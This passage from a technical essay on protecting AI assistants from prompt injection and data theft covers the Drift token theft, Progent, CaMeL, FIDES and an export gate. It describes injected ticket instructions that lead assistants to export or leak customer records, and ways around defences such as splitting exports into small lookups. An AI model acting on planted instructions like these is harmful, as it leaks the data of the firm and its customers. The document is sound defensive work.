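Whether DPoP would have stopped the Drift theft depends on where Drift kept its private keys. If they had been in the same storage as the tokens, the thieves could have taken both. If they had been in hardware that signs proofs without releasing the key, the thieves would have had to go through Drift's systems for each signature. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that the standard can't stop an attacker who can use the key in place. Such an attacker could even sign proofs for later use, unless the server requires each proof to include a fresh, unpredictable value.

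Refresh tokens also need protection, but DPoP binds them to a key only for applications that have no credentials of their own. An application on a company's server usually has its own secret, which it must present to renew a token. A thief who steals both that secret and the refresh token can get new access tokens bound to a key the thief chooses. Drift's customers could not have adopted DPoP on their own, because both Drift and Salesforce would have had to support it.

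### Alerts on export volume

An alert at the start of the bulk job would have given Cloudflare's staff less than three and a half minutes to respond, which is too little time to read the alert, decide that it is serious and disable the integration. To prevent the loss, software would have had to block the job or hold it until someone approved it.

Alerts on unusual behavior would have had a much better chance of catching the theft. The thieves first logged in about 109 hours before the main export and spent much of that time on queries that a sales chatbot rarely needs. The token and the account matched normal chatbot use, but the network addresses and the queries themselves did not, so Harika overstates the problem in writing that the stolen tokens made the thieves' queries "indistinguishable from legitimate chatbot activity". Google was also able to publish the names that the thieves' software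 gave to Salesforce, so that other companies could search their logs for them.

According to Obsidian Security's more precise description, Salesforce's logs recorded the requests, but they looked like ordinary Drift traffic to anyone who didn't know what Drift normally did. A company would first have to record which data each integration reads, how much and from where, and then look for departures from that pattern. A single bulk job is suspicious if it comes from a chatbot that has never run one, so an alert would cause few false alarms. But a thief's copy might not stand out if the integration already copies the whole customer database every night.

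Detailed logs were also hard for some companies to get. Google advised customers to open a support case with Salesforce to obtain the exact queries the thieves had run. These records help show what a thief took, but an alert has to be based on information the company receives while the thief is still preparing.

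## Designs that check each export outside the model

Okta escaped the Drift theft because Salesforce refused a valid token that came from an unapproved network address. Software outside the model can similarly check an assistant's requests by limiting which data the model receives, which tools it can use and where data may go, and by adding conditions to the export itself. A malicious ticket may still mislead the model, but it can't change what this software allows.

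Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives designers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user can also result from a model's mistake or an injected instruction. When a firm decides what the assistant can do, it should therefore assume that the model will sometimes fail.

### Filtering data before the model reads it

In 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, wrote guidance for companies that already run AI agents. Their text is a chapter in SANS's *2026 Cloud Security Exchange* eBook, which AWS's *Agentic security* introduces. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they advise companies to apply the user's permissions when the software fetches data:

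1. The server identifies the employee from the session.
2. It limits the search or database query to what that employee may see.
3. It filters the results again before they reach the model.
4. The model answers from what is left.

An employee's agent can't fetch a record that the employee can't open in the ordinary application. No instruction can make the model reveal such a record, because the model never receives it. This is safer than training a model to apply roles, which leaves the restricted text in the model's context and relies on the model not to reveal it.

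The filter needs current permissions. Many assistants search a separate copy of a company's files, so the copy has to include a record of who may read each file, and that record has to change when someone loses access.

Filtering by user does not stop someone from misusing a manager's or administrator's session. The manager is allowed to read all 40,000 customer records, so the filter removes none of them, even if the request comes from instructions injected through a ticket or from a thief using the manager's credentials. Besides filtering, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend default-deny for tool calls, which means software refuses every call that no rule allows. They consider it the most critical pattern for securing agents.

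### An export rule in Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on a call's arguments, and either allows or forbids calls that meet them. Rules that forbid take priority over rules that allow, and the software blocks any call that matches no rule.

Suppose a manager asks for a summary of ticket 7731. A policy for this task could read:

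```
forbid export_customers when { not (destination == "archive") }
allow  read_ticket      when { id == 7731 }
allow  get_customers    when { ids.length ≤ 1 }
```

The firm wrote the forbid rule, which applies to every task and blocks exports to anywhere except the firm's own archive. The allow rules apply only to this task and let the assistant read the ticket and look up one customer per call.

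If text in the ticket makes the model call the export tool, the call fails even if it names the archive, because nothing in the policy allows it. If the manager had asked for an export instead, the policy for that task would have contained one more rule:

```
allow  export_customers when { destination == "archive" }
```

Unlike the role check, Progent can treat the two requests differently because its policy depends on what the user asked for. It can't detect the thief, because the thief's typed request would produce the same rule as the manager's. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest.

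Nobody could write a policy by hand for every task, so a language model writes it from the user's message and the list of tools, before the assistant has read any outside text. The task may later turn out to need more tools, in which case the model proposes a new policy *P*′ to replace the current policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the new policy takes effect immediately only if

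*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that answers such logical questions exactly, compares the new policy with the old one. The new policy needs approval if it would allow any call that the old one did not. A ticket may still fool the model into proposing an export rule, but the rule can't take effect without approval. A firm can set the approval step to refuse all such proposals for its export tool.

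### How Progent performed on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests agents against prompt injection in four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel site and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as summarizing emails or paying a bill, and 36 attacker goals. The attacker's text arrives in data that the agent reads during a task. Researchers measure how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

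With GPT-4o as the model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of a policy to imitate a careless user. The initial policy without later updates reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed a person's approval.

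Progent also helped models that already resisted most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. A firm can avoid this problem by giving its export tool a clear name and writing that tool's rule by hand.

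*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them. It also warns that malicious tool results may lead a policy update to loosen the limits. The solver detects such an update, but somebody still has to judge it. The objection is serious for a firm that wants exact rules for hundreds of tools, but much less so for bulk export, where a firm may need rules for only a few tools and can refuse everything else.

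### CaMeL: planning before reading

Progent checks the name and arguments of a call, but not where the arguments came from. Suppose the manager writes, "Send this customer's invoice to the address in the ticket." A rule can allow the email tool, but it can't specify the right address before the assistant reads the ticket, and an attacker may have written the address in the ticket.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, records the origin of each value. It uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code step by step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design. For the ticket summary, it would work like this:

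1. A privileged model reads only the manager's message. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, requests a summary and displays it.
2. The interpreter fetches the ticket and attaches tags to the text that record its source and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns a summary. The interpreter tags the summary too.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

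An instruction in the ticket reaches only the quarantined model. It can spoil the summary, but it can't add an export to a program that the privileged model has already written.

In the invoice example, the quarantined model extracts the address from the ticket, and the address keeps its tag. A policy could then refuse to send customer data to any address with that tag, or ask the manager to confirm the address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a recipient's address came from an untrusted email and remained marked as untrusted. The injected text in that case could not change the message's subject or body.

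Other designs also fix the plan before the agent reads anything from outside. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) recommend giving each step only the tool it needs. For example, an agent would have no email tool while calculating a total. Similarly, an assistant could have an export tool only during a step that the user asked for.

### FIDES: labels that combine

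*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also uses a quarantined model but lets its planning model respond to results as they arrive. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

When the software combines two pieces of data *x* and *y*, the result gets the more restrictive label of each type:

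integrity(*x*, *y*) = U if either is U, and otherwise T

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose a customer named Alice files a ticket that Alice, the support staff and the managers may read. Other customers' records are open only to the support staff and managers. Any text based on both the ticket and those records has the readers

{Alice, support, managers} ∩ {support, managers} = {support, managers}

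so Alice may not receive it.

Two policies use these labels. A consequential action, such as a payment or an export, may run only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Data may go to a set of recipients *R* only if

*R* ⊆ readers(data)

A firm can let a tool send data out only if the request is trusted and the recipients are permitted, or it can accept either condition alone. Requiring both gives stronger protection, because meeting one condition is then not enough for an attacker.

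In the ticket example, FIDES treats the manager's message as trusted and the ticket as untrusted. It puts the ticket's text in a variable, a named container that hides its contents from the planning model. The planning model can use the quarantined model to summarize the variable and show the result to the manager. It can also open the variable, but its whole conversation then becomes untrusted, and the software blocks any later export from that conversation.

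The reader labels would also have stopped the main leaks in the Supabase and ServiceNow demonstrations. In both, an assistant copied private data into a ticket that an attacker could open. The attacker was not among the data's permitted readers, so the label check would have blocked the write even if the model had followed every injected instruction.

### What provenance costs in completed tasks

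Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 attacks still succeeded, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself.

The agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks. The table gives the rates when nobody was attacking.

| Agent with GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
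|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payments because the file is untrusted, as its policy requires. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened untrusted data unnecessarily. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used FIDES better and completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models can thus reduce these errors, but FIDES will still block payments that depend on untrusted files.

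The perfect security score also depends on how the data was labeled. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own, marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A firm doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it trusts a field that an outsider can edit, FIDES will treat an attacker's text there as trusted. RovoBlast's link would cause the same problem, because its text appeared as the user's own message.

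In tests, CaMeL also gave up usefulness for security. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash against two sets of attacks on AgentDojo tasks, and reported that CaMeL reduced the attacks' success rates from 50.4% and 34.7% to 0.3% each. But when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 63.2% without CaMeL to 28.1% with it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest, which may be fair for stronger models but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defenses that only filter text or change the prompt.

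Those lighter defenses let more attacks through. One of them repeats the user's request to keep the model on task. When *CapLite* (2026) tested this defense on eight small models, 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) succeeded.

### Later versions and products

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that task-completion figures can make systems such as FIDES look worse than they are. Many real agents ask a person for approval before any risky action, but earlier comparisons in effect gave the ordinary agent unlimited approvals and the protected agent none. Kolluri and colleagues instead counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent could complete without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asks before every risky action completed 24.3% of tasks this way, and FIDES completed 50.1%.

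Their own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1%. It gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can try to find a plan the software will allow. With o4-mini, when both systems could request approval, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%, but PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a whole text. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is dangerous for exports, because any instruction hidden in the endorsed text also becomes trusted. A firm should therefore not let an endorsement permit bulk export. The experiments assumed that people would notice and reject harmful requests, but the approval studies with Anthropic's testers and other volunteers give good reason to doubt this.

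CaMeLoT, the system of Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before CaMeL's program runs. It converts the program into a model of every path it could take and tests rules that cover the whole task. One of their rules says that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. A similar rule for exports would be

Always(export(records) ⇒ approved(export))

If a path reaches the export without an approval, the system reports that path and sends the program back to the privileged model for repair. The user learns about the missing approval at the start instead of after a long task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of agents, where injected text can pass from one agent to another, as it did at ServiceNow.

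Some of these designs are now in products. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes a gateway that checks individual arguments of tool calls against rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. Both companies profit when customers build agents with their tools, but developers can use Cedar and similar open-source software without buying either product.

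### Checks on the export itself

Provenance checks treat whatever is typed into a session as coming from its owner, so they can't stop a thief who has the manager's session. A firm needs other checks for that, and the service that produces the export should run them, because an attacker might control the assistant.

Step-up authentication can require the manager to touch a hardware security key at the moment of export, which a thief who has only copied a session token can't do. Binding the token to a cryptographic key stored on the manager's device would stop that thief earlier, but step-up authentication also helps if someone sits down at the manager's unlocked computer. Each touch should be tied to one particular export, so that a touch made for another purpose can't authorize it.

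A second person's approval protects against an attacker who controls one account. The service has to reject approvals from the account that made the request, and from software acting for the approver. The approver should see who wants the data, how many records would be exported and where they would go, and should confirm the request with the manager outside the chat.

Two approvers reduce the risk of careless approval less than simple arithmetic suggests. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw the best prompt approved 24% of unsafe requests. If two people made that mistake independently, both would approve

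0.24² ≈ 6%

of them. But a colleague who assumes that the manager has already checked the request is not independent, so the true rate would probably be higher. A phone call to the manager would do more than a second click.

A row limit restricts how many different records an account can receive in a given period. Unlike a limit on requests, it still works when one request returns thousands of records.

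Delayed delivery to a fixed destination gives people time to notice an export and cancel it. The service could notify all managers immediately and place the file in the company's archive the next day. It would ignore any destination in the request, so neither a thief nor an instruction injected through a ticket could send the file elsewhere. The delay would have helped at Cloudflare, where the thieves' export took less than four minutes.

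### Three requests at the gate

The firm with 40,000 customer records can combine these parts into a gate. Suppose its managers export the records once a year, and the thief has a manager's token but not the manager's security key. The token does not open the archive. The table shows what each part would do alone.

| Part of the gate | Manager asks | Ticket contains the instruction | Thief asks | Cost to the manager |
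|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by the user's rights | Allows | Allows | Allows | None |
| Rules for the task | Allow | Block | Allow | An occasional wrong refusal |
| Provenance check | Allows | Blocks | Allows | Has to request exports personally |
| Security key | Allows | Blocks if the manager declines | Blocks | A few seconds |
| Colleague's approval | Allows | Blocks if the colleague checks | Blocks if the colleague checks | A wait for the colleague |
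| Fixed destination and one-day delay | File arrives the next day | File stays inside the firm | File stays inside the firm | One day |

The honest manager types the request, touches the key and waits a day for the export instead of a minute. The delay hardly matters for a yearly analysis, but a firm that needs customer data during an emergency would want a faster route, such as two approvers and no delay.

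The export requested in the ticket fails before anyone sees an approval prompt, because the policy for a summary doesn't allow exports and the instruction to export came from untrusted text. These checks are more reliable than asking the manager for approval, since they don't depend on the manager's attention.

The provenance check blocks some legitimate requests. If a colleague files a ticket asking for the yearly export and the manager tells the assistant to do what the ticket says, the assistant has to refuse, because the decision to export came from the ticket. The manager could then type the request in one sentence. The same check would be much more irritating for routine tasks, such as changing a ticket's priority, so the firm should apply it strictly to exports and more loosely elsewhere.

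The thief gets past the filter, the task rules and the provenance check, but the security key stops them. A thief who also controls the manager's computer could start an export and wait for the manager to touch the key without reading the screen. The colleague's phone call would then be the best chance to prevent the export, and the delay would give the firm another day to notice it.

### Splitting the export into small reads

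An attacker can avoid the export tool and look up customers one at a time. Managers look up customers every day, so a lookup doesn't require a security key or a colleague's approval.

The task rules can stop instructions in a ticket from doing this, but the sample policy for ticket 7731 is too loose because it allows any number of calls, with one customer per call. Progent can't count earlier calls because its conditions apply only to the arguments of a single call. CaMeLoT examines whole programs, but its model leaves out how many times a loop runs, so it can't enforce a limit of 200 records either. The firm should allow only the customer who filed the ticket, whose customer number the server can supply without reading the ticket's text.

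FIDES normally doesn't restrict reading, so if its planning model opened the ticket and followed the instruction, it could look up many customers' records. The reader labels would still prevent it from putting those records in a reply to the attacker.

These checks don't restrain a thief who types the lookups, because each one is a request from a trusted user. Here the firm needs the row limit. Suppose employees rarely open more than 60 customer records a day, and the firm sets the limit at 200. Copying all the records through one account would take

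40,000 / 200 = 200 days

If the thief has *a* accounts and the firm takes *d* days to notice, the loss is at most

200 × *a* × *d* records

Under this limit, two accounts could export 1,200 records in three days, or 3% of the total. That is still a serious leak, but far smaller than a full export. An alert at 100 records could speed up detection. The limit would also restrict support staff, whose role has no such cap.

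The counter has to cover every session and tool that an account uses. Otherwise the thief can get around it by logging in again or switching from the assistant to the website. It should count the customers whose data the server returns, not rows, because a database query can join thousands of names into a single row. Such counting is unreliable if the assistant can run any SQL it writes, like the one in the Supabase demonstration, so lookup tools with a fixed purpose are safer.

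A manager who has good reason to review 500 accounts will reach the limit by the afternoon, so the firm can offer an approved export for such work. Often the manager needs only a total or an average, which the server can calculate without giving the assistant the individual records.

### Who can change the gate

The rules need maintenance because companies add tools and employees change jobs. Default-deny makes neglect less dangerous because a new tool doesn't work until it has a rule. AWS can convert a team's plain-language description of a rule into Cedar for the team to review. This saves work, but somebody still has to notice when the Cedar rule allows more than the team intended.

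Alerts take longer to set up. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behavior before a company adjusts its detection rules. The row limit and the security key work from the first day, so a company should start with those.

The gate checks only the requests that pass through it. If the firm builds it into the assistant, a thief with an integration's token, like the one Drift held, can bypass it by going directly to the customer database. The row limit and the approval step belong in front of the database, where they also apply to integrations and service accounts. An integration that copies the whole database every night would need its own exemption, tied to its network address and to one destination.

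An attacker may also try to change the gate's rules before exporting anything. If a manager's account can raise the row limit or name a new approver, a thief with that account can too. Changes to the gate should require the same security key and second person's approval as an export, and no assistant should have a tool that can make them.
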